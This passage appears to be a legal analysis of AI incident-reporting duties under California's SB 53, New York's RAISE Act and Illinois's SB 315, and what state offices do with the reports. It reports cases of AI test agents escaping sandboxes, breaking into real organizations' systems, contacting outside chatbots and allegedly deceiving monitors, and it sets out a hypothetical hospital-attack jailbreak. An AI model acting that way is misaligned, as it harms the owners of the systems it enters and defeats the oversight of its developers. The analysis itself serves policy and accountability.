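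The outcome could also depend on the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, which SB 53 does not specify. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so the company might argue that it had already raised its estimate of the risk by July. It would be odd if a company had less to report because it had missed or tolerated earlier warnings.

METR's findings change the answer from "probably not" to "uncertain" because they make deception considerably more likely. They don't affect the argument about the test. The requirement of materially increased risk is now the best ground for saying the break-in was not reportable. A developer could rely on it and not report without obviously breaking the law, but the state could also have reached the opposite conclusion. Snow testified before the report came out, so he may have had only the July facts.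 OpenAI had the logs and did not need METR to learn what was in them. SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer, and Cal OES's public view doesn't decide what OpenAI had to do.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that the category is circular. Finding out whether a model deceived its developer, and whether that increased the risk of catastrophe, usually takes an investigation. Reports are meant to give the government the information it needs to start one, but the duty to report arises only if the answers are already known. They also note that New York's and Illinois's laws define critical safety incidents in the same way, so an identical escape after January 1, 2027 would raise the same questions in all three states.

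### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed the logs of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which Claude got into the systems of real organizations. She said the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside partner that ran the tests had left them connected to the internet, although Claude was told that it had no connection. The real organizations had names very similar to the fictional ones in the test.

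Guru testified that the models had treated the intrusions as part of the exercise and that no customer data was affected. By her account, Anthropic's cases are further from the reporting threshold than OpenAI's, because there was no injury and the only misleading statement she described was in the instructions to the model. She added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which puts it outside the reporting duty.

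Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days. The Next Web reports that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta incidents triggered the California law. *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, an article by the Swiss news agency AWP, reports that Google's AI also entered other companies' systems during tests. It does not mention any injury or deception of Google, and without one of those the Google case would not be reportable either.

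In a later incident, on September 20, an OpenAI agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Training is not an evaluation, so the exception for tests would be much harder to invoke. Even so, an escape that is fully visible to the developer's monitoring and hurts nobody does not meet the definition. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company and the behavior showed the required increase in risk.

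### The attorney general's case

Bonta's office can enforce SB 53 but has pursued the break-in under older, broader laws. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on October 1. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring, which required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety.

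His November lawsuit makes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither depends on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. In the unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. In the public nuisance claim, it argues that the danger of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

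Some of the allegations would also matter under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press. That is close to the first element of the deception category, though he was describing the company's models in general. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, breaking them would violate that law even without a reportable incident. California courts allow claims under the Unfair Competition Law to rest on violations of other statutes, so the state could use SB 53 in this case.

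The investigation also produced information that the reporting duty had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time he sued. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and none was reportable as a loss of control unless someone was hurt. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan had suggested that the state would probably learn more from OpenAI's promised public account than from an SB 53 report. She may have been right about the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI evidently left many of the other incidents out of its voluntary disclosures.

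Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on either claim. The state wants a court order changing the company's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty against each defendant for every violation it proves.

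## What do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 change?

New York and Illinois copied the definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53, so an event outside that definition is also outside theirs. Both shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and require large developers to register with the state. New York also gave its regulator power to write rules. Illinois will require yearly outside audits, which could reveal a flaw that no incident rule covers.

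### How New York rewrote its law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The version the legislature passed had a longer list of reportable events, which included unauthorized use of a model and the theft or escape of its weights, according to National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). By then, she and the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promised second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first.

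Hochul set out the deal in a signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. The final text left out one of her points, which would have let a developer's incident report describe the limits of what the developer knew if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. That would have helped companies that publish their weights, because they usually can't see what other people do with the copies. The final law doesn't prevent developers from describing those limits in their reports.

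The legislature took up the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the entire December version and moves the starting date to January 1, 2027.

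In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a copy of the governor's announcement, Hochul said the RAISE Act built on California's SB 53 to create a "unified benchmark". Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said it went beyond SB 53 in significant ways. Hochul's description fits the act's definition of an incident, and Bores's fits its means of enforcement.

### What has already started in New York

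On November 10, 2026, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The registration section takes effect with the rest of the RAISE Act, so a developer can legally wait until late December to register, although earlier coverage described registration as mandatory from November.

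The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of DFS, runs the portal. In its registration, which the Act calls a disclosure statement, a developer must list its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts who can answer the state's questions. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. Large developers also share the cost of running the office.

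After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that it operates without a statement. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but don't have to register, so the state may not know who all of them are.

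DFS has also issued guidance on the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send, which are much like those California requires. National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* says the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. Attorney General Letitia James, whose office can sue for the larger penalties, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

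### The three laws compared

Arnold and Llerena wrote that the three states define a critical safety incident identically, and they are correct. The statutes list the same four kinds of incident and define catastrophic risk the same way, with the same three exclusions. Summaries of the laws are less reliable. Mondaq's article, for example, adds a requirement of "materially increased" risk to the item about models that evade control, but in the New York statute those words apply only to the deception category.

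| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, for models with a New York connection | Every frontier developer |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS | Emergency-management agency and Attorney General |
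| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

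SB 315 requires smaller frontier developers as well as large ones to report incidents, although Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as a law for large developers.

The contents of a report are also nearly the same. The reporting form in each state must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The sentence that imposes the reporting duty in Illinois omits the last item, so developers there could argue that they may leave that answer blank. None of the laws requires the initial report to explain how a flaw works, whether other models share it, or whether the developer has fixed it. In New York and Illinois, developers who learn more may file an amended report, but they don't have to.

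New York and California require a developer's framework to cover the same subjects, but New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls New York's and California's framework requirements identical, but the difference in wording could matter because a more detailed framework contains more specific promises that the developer must keep.

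The penalties apply separately in each state, so a large developer that failed to report the same incident in all three could face up to $3 million for first violations, or up to $7 million if it had broken each law before. These amounts are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit may worry it more.

### Could New York widen the duty by rule?

DFS cannot change the four kinds of incident, because they are in the statute. But section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples, which are not exhaustive, include information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists this rulemaking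 power among the Act's additions to California's law.

DIGIT would have a strong legal basis for requiring a follow-up account after an incident, since the section mentions this kind of information. The rule could require the developer to explain the flaw behind the incident and say whether it had a fix.

A rule requiring developers to report serious jailbreaks or newly discovered capabilities when no incident has occurred would be much harder to defend. DIGIT could rely on the open-ended wording and on the legislature's finding that reports help the government monitor emerging capabilities. A developer would reply that lawmakers had passed a wider list of events and then repealed it. It might add that the power to "consider" new requirements is not a power to impose them. That last argument is weak, because an office can consider new requirements without a statute allowing it to.

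The repeal is a stronger objection, because New York courts strike down rules when an agency makes a policy choice that belongs to elected lawmakers. In 2014 the state's highest court threw out New York City's limit on large sugary drinks for this reason. A rule restoring the events the legislature removed would invite the same challenge. A rule limited to flaws that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would have a better chance of surviving, because it would stay closer to the Act's purpose.

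DIGIT might obtain some of this information through registration instead. A disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a developer must renew it when that information materially changes. If DIGIT required large developers to list any model that had reached the highest danger level in the company's own framework, a developer that discovered one of its models had reached that level would have to update its statement. But the same section goes on to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to identify companies rather than track what their models can do. Illinois's registration section has nearly the same wording, so its emergency-management agency could try this too, although SB 315 has no general rulemaking section.

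DIGIT could also reduce duplicate reporting by issuing a regulation that accepts reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as New York's, provided the developer sends New York a copy. Illinois has a similar rule, but the federal standard must also include independent audits.

National Law Review's guide, written after James's November announcement, describes DFS guidance but no proposed rule. Hochul is also considering changes to the law itself, such as an emergency shut-off for a model that gets out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

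### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*). The Daily Herald reported that he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The law's duties to report incidents, register and send summaries of risks from internal use begin on January 1, 2027.

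Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit covers only section 10, which contains the framework, the transparency reports, the risk summaries and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer reported every incident it should have. However, the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer follows that procedure.

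An audit could still reveal a flaw that no incident rule covers. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biology skills until the model's safeguards resist expert attempts to break them. If the company's records show that testers broke the safeguards easily and it released the model anyway, the auditor should report a material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements, even if no one has misused the model. The auditor is entitled to any materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must also assess the company's internal controls.

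The auditor would probably miss a flaw that the company had never found, because the law requires a compliance review but does not require the auditor to test the models. The auditor could also miss a flaw that the framework does not address, and has less to check when the company's promises are vague.

Even if the auditor describes a flaw clearly, the state may not learn the details. The developer must publish the report and send it to both Illinois offices within 30 days of receiving it, but it can first remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer would probably redact a working jailbreak. The offices can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General might obtain it in a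 later investigation.

For outside scrutiny, New York will instead use its new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems itself and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. More than 80 researchers will take part, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what companies make public. They might find a jailbreak in a released chatbot that an Illinois auditor would overlook, but they would be unlikely to learn about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, which the auditor might find in the company's records.

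### The six cases in New York and Illinois

If one of the six cases is not reportable as a critical safety incident in California, it is not reportable as one in New York or Illinois either. One case could be reportable in California but not in New York, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. For example, a test agent running on an unreleased model in California might escape and injure someone by disrupting a hospital in Texas. California's reporting duty would apply, but New York's would not if nobody had built or used the model in New York. If the agent entered a New York hospital's network, the state would have a good argument that the model was operating there.

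Illinois's audits could matter most for the reported jailbreak and the discovered capability. An auditor would have to examine questions like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required. A discovered capability may also appear in the quarterly summaries. A developer can propose a different schedule for these, but New York and Illinois must agree to it. Because DFS allows 30 days after the quarter ends, a capability found on January 2 might not be reported to DIGIT until April 30.

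The framework must cover the security of unreleased models, so if weights were stolen, an auditor might trace the theft to a protection that the company had promised but not provided. If the company had provided every promised protection, the theft would not be a deviation from the framework. Illinois also protects employees responsible for critical-safety risks if they tell the state about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew about a theft could use that protection even if the company had no duty to report. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law protects workers who disclose serious dangers to public health or safety.

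The results for the misused model and the exploited assistant are the same as in California. However, a New York bank that runs the exploited assistant may have to report the attack to DFS under the department's separate cybersecurity regulation.

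## When does the clock start, and can an outsider's jailbreak report start it?

An outsider's report of a jailbreak does not by itself start the reporting clock in California, New York or Illinois. The clock starts when the developer learns of a critical safety incident, and a jailbreak with no known misuse isn't one. But the report may lead the developer to evidence of harm, and the three laws differ on how much evidence is enough to start the clock.

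### The trigger words

| State | What starts the usual clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| New York | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | 72 hours |
| Illinois | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred | 72 hours |

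California's wording is in section 22757.13, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A California Legislature analysis of the bill described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which could have expired before the developer knew anything had happened. The text in force avoids that problem. None of the three laws counts only business days, so a 72-hour clock that starts on a Friday evening runs out on Monday evening.

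New York's two triggers came out of a negotiation. According to City & State (2025), a magazine that covers New York politics, Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitively taken place. Legislators won a shorter deadline and the reference to reasonable belief. The governor's approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), mentions only a determination.

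The final text joins the two triggers with "or" without making clear which controls. If a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief on the 1st of the month and a company committee formally classifies the event on the 15th, the developer could argue that a report on the 17th is on time because it falls within 72 hours of a determination. The state would answer that the earlier trigger controls, because a company rarely determines that an incident has occurred before it has reason to believe so, and the belief trigger would otherwise have almost no effect. The state has the better argument, and the history of the negotiation supports it. DFS could settle the point by rule. Illinois, which enacted its law later, uses only the belief trigger.

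### The 24-hour duty

All three laws have a shorter deadline for emergencies, in almost the same words. Once a developer discovers that an incident of this kind "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it has 24 hours to tell "an authority". This can be any law enforcement or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and is appropriate to the nature of the incident. For an attack on a hospital's network, the FBI or the local police would be reasonable choices.

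The Future of Privacy Forum describes California's 15 days as "shortened to 24 hours" in an emergency, which suggests a single report on a faster schedule. Law firms read the New York and Illinois laws differently. Wiley Rein's client alert on New York's law explains that a developer that has told the police must still report to the state office within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also treats the Illinois emergency notice as a separate duty.

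Two separate duties make more sense in California as well, because under a single duty a developer could call a police department and never tell Cal OES. California legislators also know how to write a single duty with two deadlines. Accredited outpatient clinics, for example, must report an adverse event to a state board within five days, or within 24 hours if the threat to patients is urgent and continuing (Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 2216.3*). A developer might still satisfy both duties with one quick report to Cal OES, which is arguably a public safety agency itself. That would be harder in New York, where an office of a financial regulator receives incident reports.

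The emergency duty to give notice within 24 hours applies only when a critical safety incident exists, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. In those cases the notice can warn of further deaths but not of the first one. Only the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developers, could lead to a warning before anyone is hurt. In New York and Illinois, the emergency trigger is also stricter than the usual one, because the developer must have discovered the danger, and a reasonable belief may not be enough. A developer there might therefore owe the 72-hour report before the 24-hour notice.

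### What it means to discover an incident

No court decision or official guidance appears to explain what these trigger words mean in the AI laws. Other reporting laws use similar words, but they are only analogies that a court would not have to follow.

The federal health-privacy rules under HIPAA treat a breach as discovered on the first day that the organization knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of any employee or agent counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. If a court took the same approach to SB 53, an incident would count as discovered once the developer's security analysts knew of it, even if they had not yet told its lawyers. However, HIPAA's diligence standard is explicit, and the AI laws have no equivalent. A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when it actually knows of it, even if a more careful company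 would have known sooner.

A California law gives hospitals and clinics 15 business days to report a breach after they have "detected" it. The health-care law firm Hooper Lundy has argued that a vendor's knowledge of a breach should not count as the facility's unless the facility actually knows. On that reasoning, a contractor that runs an AI developer's bug-reporting program could hold evidence of an incident for days before the developer's clock started. The firm's argument is not a ruling, and a contractor acting as the developer's agent might be treated differently.

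Securities law separates discovery from determination. A public company must disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of determining that it is material, and must make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the attack. By analogy, a developer in California discovers an incident when it learns what happened, even if it is still deciding whether the event meets the definition. New York's "determination" looks more like the later step, but the RAISE Act does not prohibit unreasonable delay in making it, which is another reason to treat the belief trigger as controlling.

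CIRCIA also starts the clock when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. CISA explained in its 2024 proposed rule that a company may need to do some preliminary analysis before it reaches that belief, but that this should usually take hours, not days. A developer in New York or Illinois could probably take a similar amount of time to check whether an outsider's report is genuine.

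An outsider's report does not always start the clock, but the clock can start before the developer has finished investigating. An anonymous email claiming that a model "caused deaths" establishes very little, whereas an email from a hospital giving the time of the attack, the account that carried it out and the number of patients harmed contains facts that the developer can check against its own records within a day. In New York and Illinois, the test is whether those facts would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a developer could not delay the clock by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. California's wording gives more room to wait for confirmation, and City & State read it as covering only incidents that had definitely occurred.

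The deception category is harder because it requires behavior that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer may know everything its model did for weeks before judging that the behavior meets this standard, and California's clock might not start until it makes that judgment. In New York and Illinois, a developer could not wait for its risk team to finish a formal assessment if the evidence it had clearly pointed to such an increase.

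The victim's knowledge does not start the clock in any of the states. Hugging Face knew about the July 2026 break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. If that event had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have run from OpenAI's discovery.

### One jailbreak report, day by day

Suppose in 2027 a researcher sends a developer a jailbreak that makes its frontier model attack computer networks without supervision. The model is available in California, New York and Illinois. The developer reproduces the jailbreak on day 4. On day 12 it finds in its logs that criminals had already used the same method, giving the model a list of hospitals to attack and letting it run unsupervised. On day 20 the hospitals confirm that the attack killed or seriously injured 60 patients.

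| Day | What the developer learns | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher claims to have a jailbreak | No clock | No clock |
| 4 | The jailbreak works | No clock | No clock |
| 12 | Criminals used it against hospitals | Probably no clock | No clock, unless the developer also has facts pointing to mass casualties |
| 20 | The attack killed or seriously injured 60 patients | Clock starts; report due by day 35 | Clock starts; report due by day 23 |

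By day 4 the developer has verified the flaw, but that doesn't start a clock, however many times it reproduces the jailbreak. Day 12 is harder to judge, because misuse is a critical safety incident only if it causes the necessary harm, but the developer now knows which hospitals the model was used to attack and when. If newspapers had reported dozens of deaths during outages at those hospitals, a developer that knew of the reports could easily connect the deaths to the attacks. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois would probably start that day, and the reports would be due by day 15. In California the developer could argue that it had only a strong suspicion until the hospitals confirmed the cause, and report on day 35, 20 days after the other two states' deadline.

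If the attack is still endangering patients on day 20, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority by day 21 in all three states. The developer would be sensible to call the authority on day 12, when it first learns that criminals are attacking hospitals, but the 24-hour duty probably doesn't require that, because the developer doesn't yet know of any harm that would make the attack a critical safety incident.

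If the attack had killed only one patient, there might be no reporting deadline in any state, because it is doubtful that an attack on targets chosen by criminals counts as a loss of control.

Among the other test cases, the discovered capability and the exploited assistant normally start no clock, because neither is a critical safety incident. After a theft of weights, the clock starts only when the developer learns that the theft led to death or bodily injury, which could be a year after it learned of the theft. For the escaped test agent, the clock may start on the day someone reads the agent's logs and finds that it had been deceiving the developer.

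### The incentive to investigate slowly

In the example, the clock started because the developer searched its logs. If it had fixed the jailbreak on day 4 without searching them, it would not have found the misuse on day 12 and might not have heard from the hospitals on day 20. None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to search for past misuse when it receives a jailbreak report.

California's discovery trigger gives a developer the most to gain from delay, because the developer can put off both looking for an incident and concluding that one occurred. The reasonable-belief trigger makes it much harder to put off the conclusion, because a developer that has the facts can't wait for certainty. But the developer must still have learned those facts, and it's hard to say that a company has learned something from a log no one has read. The answer might be different if the company's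 monitoring software had flagged the account and an employee had dismissed the alert.

The frontier AI framework partly fills this gap, because a large developer must follow the incident procedures it describes there. If the developer promises to search for misuse after every credible jailbreak report, skipping a search would be a violation even if the search would have found nothing. A vague promise carries less risk, and smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework.

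There are also practical reasons to move quickly. A developer can't shut down the criminals' accounts until it finds them. The researcher's email is dated, so if the harm becomes public, the Attorney General can ask what the company did between receiving it and discovering the incident. Morrison Foerster advises developers to build a detection and reporting process that can meet both the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. That is good advice, but it works only if the people who receive jailbreak reports can see the misuse logs or reach someone who can.

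### Amended reports

A developer in any of the three states may amend its report, which makes the 72-hour deadline easier to meet. In the hospital example, the developer could report on day 23 that the model appears to have caused the casualties and send the technical explanation later.

But amending a report is optional. If the developer learned on day 40 that the attack had also reached a second group of hospitals, it could argue that this was part of the incident it had already reported, while the state could argue that it was a new incident with its own deadline. If the new information showed that patients were in imminent danger, the 24-hour duty would apply regardless of what the developer had already filed.

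A developer may worry that an early report will look like an admission of fault. New York's law gives large developers some reassurance. The New York State Senate's text preserves their right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a large developer that reports the hospital attack can still argue that the criminals were responsible.

### Reporting directly to the state

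The researcher can use each state's public reporting route without waiting for the developer. California's is already open. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. Members of the public have no duty to report and no deadline.

The portal's form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a researcher who has only a working jailbreak has no good answer. The state offices may review public reports but don't have to. A researcher with evidence that criminals used the jailbreak to hurt people has a much stronger reason to use the portal, especially if the developer seems uninterested.

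A report to the state does not start the developer's clock unless the information reaches the developer. A researcher who wants the deadline to run should send the developer the same evidence, with dates, account names and anything that connects the misuse to an injury, and keep a copy of the message. A more detailed explanation of the jailbreak would help the developer fix it, but only the evidence of harm could start the clock.

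A report made on the state's form could become public. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, but a report of a jailbreak that has harmed nobody may not count as one, and the researcher would then have to rely on other exemptions to keep it private. It is safer to describe what the jailbreak makes the model do and leave out the working method unless an official asks for it.

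## What do state offices do with the reports?

State offices must review the critical safety incident reports that frontier developers send them, and may pass those reports to other parts of government. In California, SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand more detail, inspect a developer or order a repair. The Attorney General enforces the law by suing. As of December 2026, no official appears to have said publicly that any developer has filed such a report, and New York and Illinois won't begin receiving them until January 1, 2027.

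### Inside Cal OES

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a unit of Cal OES, runs the state's reporting portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers also use the portal to submit their periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

An incident report must contain four items, and a developer could cover them in little more than a sentence: "On March 3, we lost control of an agent in an internal test, and it entered a hospital's network and injured two patients." An analyst reading that would not know how the agent got out or whether another could do the same.

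The text that Counsel Stack reproduces sets no deadline for Cal OES to review a developer's report and does not require a reply, so the developer may never learn what the office concluded from it.

An earlier version of the bill would have sent the reports to the Attorney General (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, July 2025). The final version sends them to Cal OES, the state's emergency agency. A company may be franker with an office that can't sue it, but the state's enforcement lawyers may not see a report unless Cal OES forwards it. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the new arrangement is meant to ensure that serious events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", though Cal OES can only do the tracking, and fixing a model is up to its developer.

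### Sharing and secrecy

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A report of a cyberattack could go to the FBI or CISA, and one about a biological weapon could go to the state's health department. Jonathan Snow, whose division at Cal OES includes Cal-CSIC, told the August hearing that Cal-CSIC was already coordinating directly with the FBI and CISA.

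The list does not include victims, local governments, other states or other AI developers. Leaving out other developers could matter if a jailbreak also works on their models. SB 53 does not stop Cal OES from warning them in general terms, but it does not clearly authorize the office to share the report with them.

Before sending a report anywhere, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but it can still send the report despite those risks.

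California's public-records exemption, which also covers reports from protected employees, does not bind a federal agency that receives a copy. To withhold the report, that agency would have to rely on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act, which protect trade secrets and some law enforcement records. A developer reporting an unrepaired flaw has good reason to ask where the report will go and to leave the method of exploiting the flaw out of the first version.

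Beginning January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor, containing anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The wording could mean the first report is due that day or sometime in 2027. SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish its reports, although reports to the Legislature are usually public. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that Cal OES will release its reports.

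The annual report may contain little more than a count. Few companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity, especially if newspapers covered the event. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. It doesn't have to include researchers' reports of jailbreaks that have harmed nobody, because the duty covers only critical safety incidents.

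### What Cal OES cannot require

The section of SB 53 on incident reports lets Cal OES collect, review, forward and summarize them. It does not let the office make a developer answer questions, hand over logs or admit an inspector. If an analyst asks how a test agent escaped, the developer can decline to answer, since filing an amended report is optional. The section allows regulations only about federal reporting rules that could stand in for the state's.

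California's Government Code gives heads of state departments a general power to investigate matters within their jurisdiction and to issue subpoenas. Cal OES might try to use that power, but a developer would argue that the Legislature gave the office a duty to review reports, not to investigate companies. There is no public sign that the office has tried to use it.

Cal OES also cannot order a developer to fix a flaw, withdraw a model or stop a test. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that an expert panel has recommended giving the state emergency shutdown authority, but that is only a proposal.

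Observers disagree about whether these limits are a defect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Reason Foundation defends the narrow approach because it leaves developers room to experiment while the state builds rules around demonstrated risks. That defense depends on the state learning about those risks. Incident reports are one of the main ways it can, but the reporting duty did not cover the summer's best-known AI break-in.

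### Has anyone filed a report?

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the August 10 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She may have meant the whole law or only its reporting duties. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but only the state knows whether it has sent a confidential report.

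When Bauer-Kahan later asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports, he discussed OpenAI's case without answering yes or no or giving a number. He also said that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly risk summaries, but did not say that it had received any.

There may be no public evidence because no incident has met the definition, which is likely given how much harm most of the categories require. Or a developer may have filed a report that remains confidential, or failed to file one it owed. A count of zero in the first annual report could rule out a confidential report, but not a failure to file.

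The preparations were also incomplete. The CalMatters transcript shows that Cal-CSIC briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations after the summer's break-ins, when the law had been in effect for more than six months. Snow said more briefings were planned and the center was still writing the standard procedures that would give the state "clear response options" and bring in the right agencies.

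His center also has a lot of other work. Cal-CSIC helps public bodies defend their computer networks, and Snow said it was concentrating its outreach on California's more than 1,300 water districts. On the day of the hearing, the governor announced a new AI cyber-defense program at the center. Its cybersecurity experience should help it assess an AI-run cyberattack, but judging whether a model deceived its developer or helped someone make a toxin takes different expertise.

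The only relevant hire publicly known is Michael Chen, who moved to Cal OES after helping to write a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 while at the University of Oxford. The report's author list does not give his new job title, and the number of people who handle SB 53 reports does not appear to be public.

So far the state has learned more from other sources. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI can change that promise, though it covers more than SB 53.

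Other states have had to ask AI companies for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Most of them have no frontier-AI reporting law of their own.

### Which reports should come first?

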